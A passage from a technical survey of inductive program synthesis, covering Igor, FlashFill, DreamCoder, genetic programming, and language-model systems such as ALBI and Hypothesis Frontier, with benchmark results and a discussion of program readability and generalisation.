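Here if(c,p,q) means "p if c is true, otherwise q", and Ω means "undefined". The longest example only shows that the calculation continues past the third test, so Igor1 writes Ω for the rest.

The merged expression handles lists of up to three elements. To go further, Igor1 looks for repetition. The second line is the first with tail(x) in place of x, and the same replacement turns the second line into the third. Igor1 assumes that the pattern continues and replaces the nested tests with a function that calls itself:

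```
G1(x) = head(G2(x))
G2(x) = if(empty(tail(x)), x, G2(tail(x)))
```

These two equations find the last element of a list of any length. Igor1 learned them from four examples in 0.004 seconds. With one fewer example, it returned no program, and the same was true of the other nine functions that Kitzelmann and Schmid tested. This kind of failure is useful because the user does not get a wrong program that looks right. The hardest of the ten functions rearranges the lists inside a list, following a cycle of three rules. Igor1 learned it from 12 examples in about seven seconds, and the resulting program had five recursive equations.

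Igor1 is fast because its scope is narrow. It can reverse a list but not sort one, because sorting depends on the elements' values, not only their positions. The user must supply the simplest cases in order, with no gaps or mistakes, and cannot add ready-made functions.

Igor2 accepts such functions and combines the analysis of examples with some search. Schmid, Hofmann and Kitzelmann (2009), in *Analytical Inductive Programming as a Cognitive Rule Acquisition Devise*, gave it the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The examples were the solutions for one, two and three discs, which take one, three and seven moves. In the table, the stack starts on peg A and has to reach peg C, B is the spare peg, and disc 1 is the smallest:

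| Discs | Moves, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1: A→C |
| 2 | 1: A→B, 2: A→C, 1: B→C |
| 3 | 1: A→C, 2: A→B, 1: C→B, 3: A→C, 1: B→A, 2: B→C, 1: A→C |

Igor2 received each solution as a single expression, with every move nested inside the one that follows it.

Igor2 starts with the most specific single rule that covers all the examples. In all three solutions the final move takes disc 1 to peg C, but the solutions differ in everything else, so the rule contains variables whose values the input does not settle. It cannot run. Igor2 can repair such a rule by splitting the inputs into cases, by calling a function (possibly the one it is defining), or by inventing a new function for the missing part. For this puzzle it separates the one-disc case from the others and reuses the shorter solutions. The first three moves for three discs are the two-disc solution with B and C swapped, and the last three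 are the two-disc solution with A and B swapped. After 0.076 seconds Igor2 returned two rules. With simpler names, and with the steps in order instead of nested, they are

```
hanoi(1, A, B, C):   move disc 1 from A to C

hanoi(n, A, B, C):   hanoi(n-1, A, C, B)
                     move disc n from A to C
                     hanoi(n-1, B, A, C)
```

The program moves the smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, then moves the smaller discs on top of it. This is the standard solution for any number of discs, and someone who reads the code could use it to solve the puzzle by hand.

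The task was easier than "three examples" suggests, because each example is a complete and optimal solution, already written as a nested expression that exposes the repetition. Someone has to produce those solutions first. For related puzzles, Schmid and colleagues suggested using a planning program and converted the plans into Igor2's notation by hand.

Some of the programs Igor returns are harder to read than the Hanoi rules. For the task of building a tower of blocks in a given order, Igor2 invented the function Sub1(s(O), S) = O, where s(O) is the block that belongs directly on top of O and S is the current state of the blocks. The reader has to work out that Sub1 returns the block that belongs directly beneath the one it is given, as with p1 in the grandparent program. Kitzelmann and Schmid describe their learned program for reversing a list as correct but unusual in form. They also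 added the meaningful names in their published programs afterwards, since Igor1 produces only names like G1 and G2.

One extension of Igor2 uses higher-order functions such as *fold*, which combines the elements of a list one after another, so that folding 1, 2, 3 and 4 with addition gives 10. Igor2 checks whether the examples fit such a function and, if they do, only has to find its argument. This makes the programs shorter, but readers need to know what *fold* does to understand them. According to *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World*, a review by Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2015), no studies had yet compared people's solutions in detail with those of such systems, or tested whether people could still understand a system's solution when it differed from their own.

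### FlashFill: keeping every program that fits

More people need to clean up a column of untidy text than write recursive functions. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) studied requests on Excel help forums and found that people usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would suggest a formula, the user would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days. Gulwani built a prototype that generated the program from the user's examples, without the expert. It became the FlashFill feature of Excel 2013.

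FlashFill searches for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one kind of task. Each program joins pieces of text, which are either constants, such as a hyphen, or substrings of the input. The text around a substring can determine where it starts and ends ("just after the first comma"). Programs can also use loops and if-then choices. Gulwani left out some features of ordinary text patterns so that the search would finish in a fraction of a second.

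Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe an Excel user who wanted to extract city names from addresses and gave one example, Cambridge. Two of the many programs that fit it are

```
A:  SubStr2(v1, AlphTok, 3)
B:  SubStr(v1, Pos(CommaTok, ε, 1), Pos(ε, CommaTok, 2))
```

Program A returns the third unbroken run of letters in the input v1. Program B returns the text from just after the first comma to just before the second. (The symbol ε stands for "anything".) They give the same answer for the first row but not for every other row:

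| Input | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145 | Cambridge | Cambridge |
| 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | Los | Los Angeles |
| 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 | Seattle | Seattle |
| 560 Heal St,San Mateo, CA 94129 | San | San Mateo |

If the user now types "Los Angeles" in the second row, A no longer fits the examples. A second example of Seattle would not have helped, because both programs get it right.

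**Storing the programs.** FlashFill finds more than a million programs that extract "Cambridge" from the first address, and it can keep them all because they share parts. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to describe where the substring starts and 1,000 ways to describe where it ends. Any start can go with any end, which makes a million programs, but FlashFill stores only the two lists, which have 2,000 entries in total.

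The output might also consist of several pieces whose boundaries are not known in advance. FlashFill therefore builds a graph with a node at each end of the output and between every two adjacent letters. "Cambridge" has nine letters, so there are 10 nodes. An arrow runs from each node to every later one, 45 in all, and is labelled with every expression that produces the letters in between. Any path from the first node to the last is a complete program. The 45 arrows cover all 256 ways of cutting the word into pieces.

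A *version space* is the set of all programs that fit the examples. *PBD using version space algebra*, by Tessa Lau and colleagues, introduced a way to build large version spaces from small ones in systems that learn from a user's demonstrations.

**Intersecting the sets.** FlashFill builds a second graph for the second example and combines it with the first. Each node in the combined graph is a pair of positions, one in each output, and FlashFill keeps an arrow only if the same expression can label it in both graphs. It keeps Program B, which labels the arrows that span all of "Cambridge" and all of "Los Angeles", and drops the constant "Cambridge", which cannot produce any part of "Los Angeles".

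Program A's expression produces all of "Cambridge" but only the "Los" of "Los Angeles". In the combined graph, it leads to a node where the first output is complete and the second is not. No arrow can add letters to only one output, so the path cannot be completed. FlashFill removes A and all the other programs that fail without running them one at a time.

When the combined graph contains no complete path, FlashFill divides the examples into groups, finds programs for each group, and looks for a test on the input that tells the groups apart. In one task it learned to add the area code 425 only to phone numbers with fewer than three groups of digits. The same mechanism catches some typing errors. A user who was turning "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. That example ended up in its own group, and no test on the inputs could tell it apart from the others,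 so the prototype asked the user whether "Kimberly, J." was meant.

Several programs usually fit all the examples. Extracting the text between the first and *last* commas also gives the correct answer for all four addresses, and the choice between that program and program B matters only if an address has a third comma. Gulwani similarly notes that the forum users needed a program that was right for the rows in their spreadsheet, and that different programs could meet that need.

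When several programs fit the user's examples but give different outputs on other inputs, FlashFill has to pick one. Gulwani's prototype preferred simpler programs, using rules he wrote by hand. For example, programs with fewer pieces ranked higher, and substrings of the input ranked above constants. Singh and Gulwani show why such rules go wrong. A user who wants to put "Mr. " in front of every name gives the example Roger → Mr. Roger. More than ten million programs fit this example, including some that copy the "r" of "Mr." from the end of "Roger" and would turn Simon into "Mn. Simon". A preference for constants would avoid this mistake, but it would fail for a user who wants to turn Mark Sipser into M.Sipser, where the "M" has to come from the input.

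They therefore learned the ranking from data. Each program's score is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a substring relative to the whole output and how often a given text pattern occurs in practice. Gradient descent sets the weights so that, in training tasks with known answers, at least one correct program scores above all the incorrect ones. Over 175 tasks, the average number of examples users would need fell from 4.17 with the hand-written rules to 1.48 with the learned ranking, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

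This is a large improvement, and it makes FlashFill a mixed case in the comparison with neural learning. The program is symbolic, but when several programs fit the examples, numerical weights determine which one the user gets. The user can read the program to see how it will treat the next row, but not to see why FlashFill selected it over millions of others.

**What the user can read.** By default the user sees no program, only filled cells. Gulwani's prototype ran all the surviving programs on every row and highlighted the cells where they disagreed, so that the user knew where to look. But a cell can also be right for the wrong reason. A colleague, Ben Zorn, wanted to count visits to the web pages in a directory called "pictures". He gave examples in which the visit count was copied for those pages and replaced by 0 for all others. The prototype filled in the column correctly, and Gulwani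 then looked at the program:

```
Switch((b1, v2), (b2, ConstStr(0)))
b1 = Match(v1, SlashTok, 6)
b2 = not Match(v1, SlashTok, 6)
```

The program copies the count if the address contains at least six slashes, rather than looking for the word "pictures". This happened to be true of the picture pages and no others. A page such as /um/people/sumitg/pubs/2011/talk.html would be counted by mistake, and /um/people/sumitg/pictures/index.html would be missed. Checking the filled cells would not have revealed this, since they were all correct, but anyone who knows the notation can see it in the three lines of code. The example is one of the better arguments for readable programs in this literature, although Gulwani uses it to show the tool's ingenuity.

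Most users do not know the notation. *CLX* (2018), which presents a competing tool, objects that FlashFill's users have to verify results row by row and cannot understand the program. Programmers might struggle as well. *Deep API Programmer* (2017) prints a FlashFill program that rearranges a list of names. The program uses numbered patterns such as REGEX7 to locate five pieces of the input, then joins them with six commas, inside a long chain of nested brackets. Every step is explicit, but it is still hard to tell what the whole program does.

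Microsoft's researchers later treated readability as a design goal in itself. Cambronero and Gulwani (2022) describe FlashFill++, whose DSL they designed to generate readable code in Python, PowerFx or Excel's formula language. They report that it produces better code than comparable systems. Users get a formula in a language that they or a colleague may already know, which is a considerable improvement on REGEX7. The need for this work suggests that symbolic representations are not automatically readable.

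### DreamCoder: learning the language as well as the programs

FlashFill works well because Gulwani chose a good DSL. Library learning tries to automate part of that choice. The learner begins with a few basic functions, solves some tasks, and turns code that recurs in the solutions into new functions for later use. This resembles predicate invention, except that the new function has to be useful across many tasks.

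The best-known system is DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues. It repeats three stages. It first searches for programs that solve its current tasks, then compresses the solutions by moving shared parts into its library. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task's solution will use.

Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, give a formula for the compression stage. If P is the set of solved programs and H a set of new functions, or helpers, the learner looks for the H that maximises

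CU(H, P) = Σ_{h∈H} |h| · occ(h, P)

where |h| is the size of helper h and occ(h, P) is the number of programs that contain it, leaving out cases where it occurs only inside another helper. The formula favours pieces of code that are both long and common.

Their own experiments use a task in which people or programs build black-and-white patterns from six basic shapes and seven operations. Suppose three solutions contain a diagonal cross, made by adding a diagonal line to its mirror image and written as add(diagonal, reflect(diagonal)). The cross has size 4 (two operations and two shapes), so its utility is 4 × 3 = 12. The mirrored line alone, reflect(diagonal), has size 2. If it occurs in those three solutions and two more, its utility is 2 × 5 = 10, so the learner picks the cross.

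The helper can shorten later searches. A pattern that combines a cross with a square and inverts the result takes seven symbols without the helper (invert, add, the four symbols of the cross, and square) and four with it. There are at most 13⁷, or about 63 million, sequences of seven symbols from the original 13. With the cross as a fourteenth symbol, there are at most 14⁴ = 38,416 sequences of four. As with predicate invention, the gain depends on reuse, and it would disappear if the library filled up with functions that the learner never used again.

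The neural network reduces the search further by changing its order. It gives each possible next symbol a probability, and the search tries the most probable programs first. If the right program has probability q, at most 1/q programs can be at least as probable, since probabilities add up to no more than 1. With 14 equally likely symbols, the four-symbol program has probability 1/14⁴, and the search might have to try all 38,416 candidates. If the network gives each correct symbol a probability of one half, q is 1/16, and the search needs to try at most 16 candidates. DreamCoder trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on invented ones (the "dreaming" in its name). To invent tasks, it writes random programs with its current library, runs them, and trains the network to recover each program from its output. A badly trained network makes the search slower, but it cannot make a wrong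 program pass, because DreamCoder still checks every candidate against the task.

A reader therefore gets both a short program and the library it depends on. The program may be only a line long, but the functions it calls have no meaningful names, and their definitions may use other learned functions, which use others in turn. Expanding them all produces the long program that the library was meant to avoid. The library helps a reader only if its functions match ideas the reader already has, as "diagonal cross" does but a fragment that happens to occur in five solutions may not.

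The same question arises in ILP. *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* reports an experiment in which a learner using Metagol's technique worked through a set of Gulwani's spreadsheet tasks. When it could call programs it had already learned, it found new programs faster and they were more compact. The review also warns that a large hierarchy of automatically named sub-tasks can confuse users if the names do not describe what the sub-tasks do.

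Some evidence suggests that people would choose different functions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of patterns and let them save any intermediate result as a helper. For half of the participants, the targets came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, so a helper could be worth saving for later patterns. The helpers people saved suggest that they were anticipating future tasks. Neither DreamCoder-style compression, which looks only at tasks already solved, nor programs written by a language model reproduced this behaviour. The study measured which helpers people make, not which ones they can understand, so it is only indirect evidence about readability. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the most economical library is the one a person would find natural.

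### Genetic programming and symbolic regression

Genetic programming, which John Koza made widely known in the early 1990s, needs far less structure in its examples than Igor does. It requires only a way to run a program and score how well it did. The system starts with a population of random programs and produces new ones by *mutation*, which replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with new random code, and *crossover*, which swaps parts between two programs. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

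When the programs are mathematical formulas and the score measures their fit to numerical data, the task is *symbolic regression*. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula the user has chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. Genetic programming is the traditional method, though not the only one.

A compact example is finding Kepler's third law, a formula for the length of a planet's year, T, from its average distance to the Sun, a. For the planets from Mercury to Saturn, the distances are 0.387, 0.723, 1, 1.524, 5.203 and 9.537 times the Earth's, and the years last 0.241, 0.615, 1, 1.881, 11.862 and 29.447 Earth years. Suppose the population contains the formulas a × a and √a + 1. Crossover can swap the second a of the first formula for the √a of the second, which produces a + 1 and Kepler's law, T = a × √a.

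To choose between formulas, a common score adds a penalty for size to the error:

score = error + λ · size

A lower score is better. Size is the number of symbols in the formula, and λ sets how much accuracy one more symbol has to bring. With the average error in years and λ = 0.1, the scores are

| Formula for T | Size | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4.53 | 4.63 |
| a + a | 3 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
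| a × a | 3 | 12.89 | 13.19 |
| a × √a | 4 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| a × √a + (a − a) × (a + 1) | 12 | 0.002 | 1.20 |

The choice of λ affects which formula wins. Above about 1.5, T = a would win despite its large error, because the penalty for three more symbols would exceed the reduction in error. At zero, the last two formulas would tie, and any longer one that also fitted the rounding errors in the data would beat both. Many systems avoid fixing λ in advance by returning the best formula of each size, so that the user can see when extra length no longer improves the fit much.

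As with FlashFill, several answers can fit the same few examples. For the four inner planets alone, the formula T = (a + a × a)/2 is off by only 0.02 years on average, but for Saturn it predicts a year of about 50 Earth years instead of 29.

The last formula in the table shows a constant problem in genetic programming. Since a − a is always zero, everything after the plus sign is useless. Programs in an evolving population tend to fill up with such code and keep growing after their scores have stopped improving, which researchers call *bloat*. One explanation is that useless code protects a program's offspring from mutation and crossover, which usually do damage. A random change to a × √a, for example, almost always makes it worse. In the 12-symbol version, three of the symbols belong to (a + 1), which is multiplied by zero, so a change that starts at any of them has no effect. Those three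 symbols are a quarter of the places where a change could start, and the share would rise to three quarters if the useless bracket grew to 27 symbols. Longer formulas would then have more offspring that work as well as their parents, even though the extra length wouldn't improve their predictions.

Another explanation, which does not depend on such protection, is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, since useless code can be added in endless ways. A search that ignores length will therefore tend to drift towards long programs. Both effects probably contribute. A size penalty or length limit counteracts them, but if it is too strict it also removes the longer intermediate programs from which a good solution might have developed.

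Evolving a program is slow compared with deriving it from an analysis of the examples. Kitzelmann and Schmid quote a time of 570 seconds for ADATE, an evolutionary system that writes functional programs, to learn to reverse a list, whereas Igor1 took less than half a second. ADATE ran on a much slower machine, but that probably doesn't account for a factor of more than a thousand. Kitzelmann and Schmid attribute the gap to the fact that ADATE can learn many programs that Igor1 cannot, and has to search among all of them.

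An evolved program can use a strategy that people easily understand but would not choose. Schmid and colleagues cite a program for building a tower of blocks, which Koza evolved from 166 examples. It puts every block on the table and then builds the tower. They object that even a young child would not put blocks on the table first when they could go straight to their final place. Igor2 needed only nine examples to learn rules that always gave the shortest solution, but those examples were themselves optimal solutions, and Igor2 also used background knowledge.

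Symbolic regression gives its user an equation, which at its best is the most readable result of any method in this section. Anyone with school algebra can calculate with T = a × √a, compare it with known physics and see how it behaves at extreme values. Algebra software can also remove a term such as (a − a) × (a + 1). Bloat is harder to clean up in programs with conditions, because a branch that no example has ever reached may still run on a new input. A reader can't safely ignore such a branch, and the examples give no evidence that what it does is right. (In newer systems a language model writes the variations, and the next section takes up both those systems and measurements of bloat in the formulas they produce.)

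## Language models that propose programs

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It can write programs because its training text includes a great deal of code. An inductive programming system can therefore use a language model to generate candidate programs, whereas Popper uses a solver and genetic programming uses random changes. In the systems described here, a language model writes each candidate and ordinary software runs it on the examples. If the candidate fails, the system usually adds the failures to the next prompt, the text given to the model, and tries again.

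Language models go further than DreamCoder, whose neural network only changes the order of a search. They can produce a ten-line program at the first attempt, without working through the shorter ones. However, they do not search systematically. If Popper finishes its search without a solution, none exists within its limits, whereas a language model's failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

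The user can read the program a language model proposes, but not the computation that produced it. Suppose a model proposes the father-then-mother clause for grandparent. The clause explains why Jake counts as Ted's grandparent, but not why the model chose it over other clauses that fit the same examples. That choice depends on billions of weights, much as FlashFill's choice of program depends on a much smaller learned ranking model. Someone who only wants to predict the program's next answer can ignore the weights.

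A language model that proposes bad programs wastes time but does no other harm if the checker can test everything the user cares about. If the checker can test only a sample of cases, a wrong program may pass.

A system in which a language model writes programs may not give the user a program. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a model write thousands of small programs about uncertain situations, ran them to calculate probabilities, and trained other language models on the results. The programs were readable, but the final product was the weights of the trained models.

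### ALBI: Popper's loop with a language model

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, kept Popper's cycle of generating, testing and constraining, but replaced the solver with a language model. The prompt contains the background knowledge, all the examples and the mode declarations, and asks for three candidates: a simple one, a more specific one and one with a different structure. A Prolog system then tests each candidate and gives it a score:

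- 100 + (percentage of positive examples covered), if the candidate covers no negative example
- F₁ / (1 + number of negative examples covered), otherwise

F₁ is a standard measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of covered examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that the candidate covers. In the nine-person family used earlier, the rule "A is the father of some C, and C is a parent of B" covers four of the seven positive examples and no negative ones, so it scores 157. The rule "A is a parent of someone" covers all seven positives but also four negatives, so its F₁ is 0.78 and its score is 0.78/5, or about 0.16. Any candidate without false positives therefore scores higher than any candidate with them.

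ALBI would keep the father-then-parent rule, remove the four examples it covers, and prompt the model for rules that cover the other three. If the best candidate covers negative examples, the next prompt describes the failure and includes some of the examples the candidate got wrong. This feedback replaces Popper's constraints but is weaker, because a language model can repeat a failed program despite the description. Once ALBI has a complete program, it prompts the model three times for a simpler version and keeps the simplest one that passes the tests.

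Benterki and colleagues compared ALBI with Popper on 30 standard ILP tasks, including list programs, the rules of games, and robot movements. Popper and all three versions of ALBI solved every task:

| System | Mean iterations | Mean time per task | Mean iterations with anonymised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 s | not tested |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 s | 2.6 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 s | 2.5 |
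| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 s | 1.9 |

The models usually needed only one or two attempts, but each was slow, so ALBI generally took four to twenty times as long as Popper. In one exception, Popper needed 1,186 seconds and ten rounds, while every version of ALBI finished within two rounds. Every system scored 100%, so the tasks were too easy to show which can solve more. They also came from Popper's benchmark suite, which Benterki and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

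The two systems also searched different spaces. Only Popper received limits on the number of variables, conditions and clauses, which made ALBI's task harder. But the language models used parts of Prolog that the task did not include. On one puzzle, ALBI used a built-in test for inequality and found a two-rule program in four iterations, while Popper, which did not have that test, took 26.

Language models may also have seen these tasks, or similar ones, in their training text. To check whether the models relied on familiar words, Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name, such as "parent", with a label such as p1. The models still solved all 30 tasks but took 1.4 to 1.7 times as many iterations. This is good evidence that they did not depend on the names, but weaker evidence against memory in general, because renaming leaves the pattern of facts unchanged and a model could recognise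 that pattern.

Removing the meaningful names left the reader with a longer program in two cases. For the inequality puzzle, the program grew from two rules to seven. For a task about scoring in a game, Gemini's solution grew from 8 literals to 18. Both longer programs passed the same tests. Meaningful names, usually considered a help to the reader, also helped the model find a shorter program in these cases.

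ALBI's simplification step can make a program easier to read. For a function that checks whether every number in a list is even, GPT 5.4 Pro turned the recursive rule

```
f(A) :- head(A,B), even(B), tail(A,C), f(C).
```

into

```
f([A|B]) :- even(A), f(B).
```

where [A|B] stands for a list with first element A and remainder B. The same step damaged a correct program on a task called Andersen's analysis, which works out what memory locations each variable in a computer program might refer to. GPT 5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. The task had no negative examples, so the tests could not reject a rule for covering too much.

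Popper also went wrong on this task, with a solution that relied on coincidences in the background knowledge and would fail on larger programs. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules on its first attempt, probably because it had learned them from its training text. The language model's opaque knowledge was more useful here than an exact search, but the examples could not confirm that its answer was right. Someone had to recognise the textbook solution, which they could do because the program was readable.

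### Fitting the examples without finding the concept

In most applications nobody knows the correct program in advance, so it is difficult to measure how often a program fits the examples for the wrong reason. Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, built a benchmark around hidden formulas to make this measurable. Each problem consists of several small "worlds" of objects. The objects may have the properties P and Q, and the relations R and S may hold between them. Some objects in each world carry a label. The system has to find one formula φ(x) that is true of exactly the labelled objects in every world:

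{a in W : φ(a) is true in W} = T_W, for every world W

where T_W is the set of labelled objects in W. The formulas can say "for all" (∀) as well as "there is" (∃). For example,

∀y (R(x,y) → ∃z S(y,z))

is true of x if everything that x is related to by R is itself related to something by S.

Batzoglou generated the labels from a hidden formula and tried to rule out shortcuts. The generator keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if that world eliminates at least one surviving rival. It also discards problems that a formula without ∀ or ∃ could solve. Even so, other formulas will always fit any finite set of worlds. Such a formula can split the objects into cases and describe each case separately, much like a logic program with one rule for each example.

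The benchmark therefore reports two success rates. One counts every formula that fits, and the other only those that exceed the hidden formula by at most 25 nodes, where a node is roughly one symbol. Batzoglou then tested the formulas that fit on five new worlds per problem. These are the results for six models on the main version of the task, which has 375 problems and hides no facts:

| Model | Fits all given worlds | Fits within the size limit | New worlds matched: formula at most 1 node larger than the hidden one | New worlds matched: larger formulas |
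|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 25.3% | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% | 86.8% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced formulas that fit the given worlds about equally often, but GPT-5.2's were much more often bloated.

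Harder problems might produce both longer formulas and worse generalisation, which would make length look more harmful than it is. To control for this, Batzoglou compared formulas that different models had found for the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the hidden formula. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds and bloated ones 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of the problems and worse on 3%.

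This is some of the clearest evidence that short programs generalise better, but it comes from a setting that favours them. A short formula generated every label, so a much longer formula that fits the labels usually expresses a different concept. The result therefore does not answer Domingos's objection to Occam's razor, since real concepts need not be short in the available vocabulary.

Another version of the benchmark shows that even compact formulas can fail on new worlds. It adds contrasting worlds, whose labels a correct formula must *not* reproduce exactly. The best models solved about 80% of these problems, but their compact formulas matched only 7% to 17% of new ordinary worlds, and their larger formulas matched 1% to 9%. Batzoglou attributes this to the many different formulas that satisfy the given worlds in this version, which mean that a formula of the right size can still have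 the wrong meaning.

Symbolic search did well on the same problems. Batzoglou used Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, and gave it 30 minutes per problem. With formula templates designed for this benchmark, it fitted 65.9% of the main problems, more than any of the models. With a generic search it fitted 48.8%, and an ILASP-based search fitted 15.7%. The templates gave Z3 a language bias that suited the hidden formulas, but an ordinary user would not have such templates.

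### Repairing and shortening a model's formulas

In these tests each model had a single attempt. Batzoglou's follow-up, *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), combines up to six attempts with symbolic editing. After each attempt, the system checks the formula on every object and lists its false positives (objects it wrongly includes) and false negatives (objects it wrongly leaves out). It then looks for a small condition r that excludes false positives, or a condition e that brings in false negatives, and tries patched formulas such as

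φ ∧ r,  φ ∨ e,  (φ ∧ r) ∨ e

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The best formula so far, with its remaining errors, goes into the next prompt.

For example, in the family of nine, suppose the concept is "x is a grandparent" and the model proposes "x has a child". That is true of five people, but two of them, b and f, have no grandchildren. A repair could add the condition "x has a child who has a child", which is true of the other three and false of b and f. This makes the original condition redundant, so a separate simplification step can delete it. The system accepts a simplification only if the shorter formula gives the same answer for every object in the given worlds.

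Batzoglou compared Hypothesis Frontier with repeated prompting, in which the model receives the original problem up to six times and the system keeps the best answer. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points, and used fewer calls to the model. These comparisons do not separate the effects of feedback, repair and simplification. Repairs reduced the number of errors in most faulty formulas but fully corrected only 1% to 8% of them, so much of their benefit may come from giving the model a better starting point.

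The newest models took part in a test on 64 problems that Batzoglou selected largely for their difficulty:

| Model | Fits all given worlds: repeated prompting | Fits all given worlds: Hypothesis Frontier | Also correct on all new worlds: repeated prompting | Also correct on all new worlds: Hypothesis Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
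| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

Claude Fable 5, which Batzoglou tested only with Hypothesis Frontier, fitted 75.0% and was correct on all new worlds for 26.6%. The strongest of these models no longer had serious difficulty fitting the given worlds, but they still struggled to find the hidden concept. The large gains from Hypothesis Frontier mostly disappear in the last two columns.

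The formulas that fit were often far too long for anyone to understand. Those from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 256 nodes before the final simplification and 197 after. Across all models, simplification shortened 46% of the fitting formulas on these 64 problems and 35% on a broader set of 300. The rate of exact agreement with all new worlds rose only slightly, from 18.9% to 20.0% on the 64 problems and from 30.4% to 33.6% on the 300.

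Shortening a formula helped mainly when the formula became as short as the hidden one. Every formula no larger than the hidden one was correct on all new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of formulas that were more than 25 nodes larger. When two formulas were both larger than the hidden one, the shorter had no clear advantage. A user has no hidden formula to compare with, so they cannot tell whether a 40-node formula is a bloated version of a simple concept or a fair description of a complicated one.

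Z3 with its special templates remained competitive. On the 300-problem set, it fitted 59.7% of the problems and was correct on all new worlds for 54.3%. Kimi K2.7 Code with Hypothesis Frontier fitted more, 64.7%, but was correct on the new worlds for only 39.0%. On the 64 difficult problems, Z3 fitted 28.1% and was correct on the new worlds for 25.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol fitted far more of these and was also correct on the new worlds more often. The two approaches solved partly different problems, so running Z3 first and the language model on the rest solved more than either alone.

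### Asking for the most useful example

When several programs fit the examples, the system can also ask the user for another example. FlashFill's prototype highlighted cells where those programs gave different outputs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) presents a way to choose the question expected to narrow down the programs the most.

Their algorithm samples many programs from a language model, runs them on a fixed set of inputs, and groups together those that give the same outputs throughout. Each group has a weight, which starts as its share of the sampled programs that fit the examples. These weights are the *prior*, the learner's estimate of how likely each program is before it asks anything. The algorithm then picks the input whose answer it expects to be most informative. For programs that always give the same output for the same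 input, this measure comes to

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the total weight of the programs that return y for input x. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Take the earlier task of extracting a city from an address. Suppose the model has written eight programs that fit the Cambridge example. Four return the third run of letters, three return the text between the first two commas, and one returns the text between the first and last commas. Three possible questions are

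| Address | Answers, with number of programs | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 | Seattle (8) | 0 bits |
| 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | Los (4); Los Angeles (4) | 1 bit |
| 12 Elm St,San Jose, Unit 4, CA 95112 | San (4); San Jose (3); San Jose, Unit 4 (1) | 1.41 bits |

The algorithm queries the user about San Jose. If the user answers "San Jose", the algorithm keeps only the programs that use the first two commas. It stops as soon as one group has more than half of the weight and returns a program from that group.

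Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. If the correct group starts with weight p, no more than one half, and every answer is certain to provide at least γ bits, the algorithm asks at most

⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With γ = 1, even a program with one chance in a million would take at most 19. The limit concerns when the algorithm stops, and the answer can still be wrong. That happens when a wrong group has more initial weight than the correct one and agrees with every answer the user gives. In the address example, a ninth program that returned the third run of letters would have given that group five ninths of the weight. The algorithm would have returned the wrong program without asking anything.

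Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm with six small open models on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions with their names hidden, and compared it with a language model that chose its own questions. Starting from ten examples, the algorithm raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 29.9% to 41.5% and Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2%, but lowered Ministral-8B from 26.4% to 22.6%. In most settings it also needed fewer examples. However, all the models were overconfident, and the group with the most weight was correct far less often than its weight implied.

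Models of this size are much weaker than the ones in the previous tests, so these accuracies are a poor guide to what the method could achieve today. The overconfidence matters more for the argument about explanations. The user can read the final program but cannot inspect the weights that the algorithm relies on to ask enough questions, and those weights were often misleading.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolution with a language model

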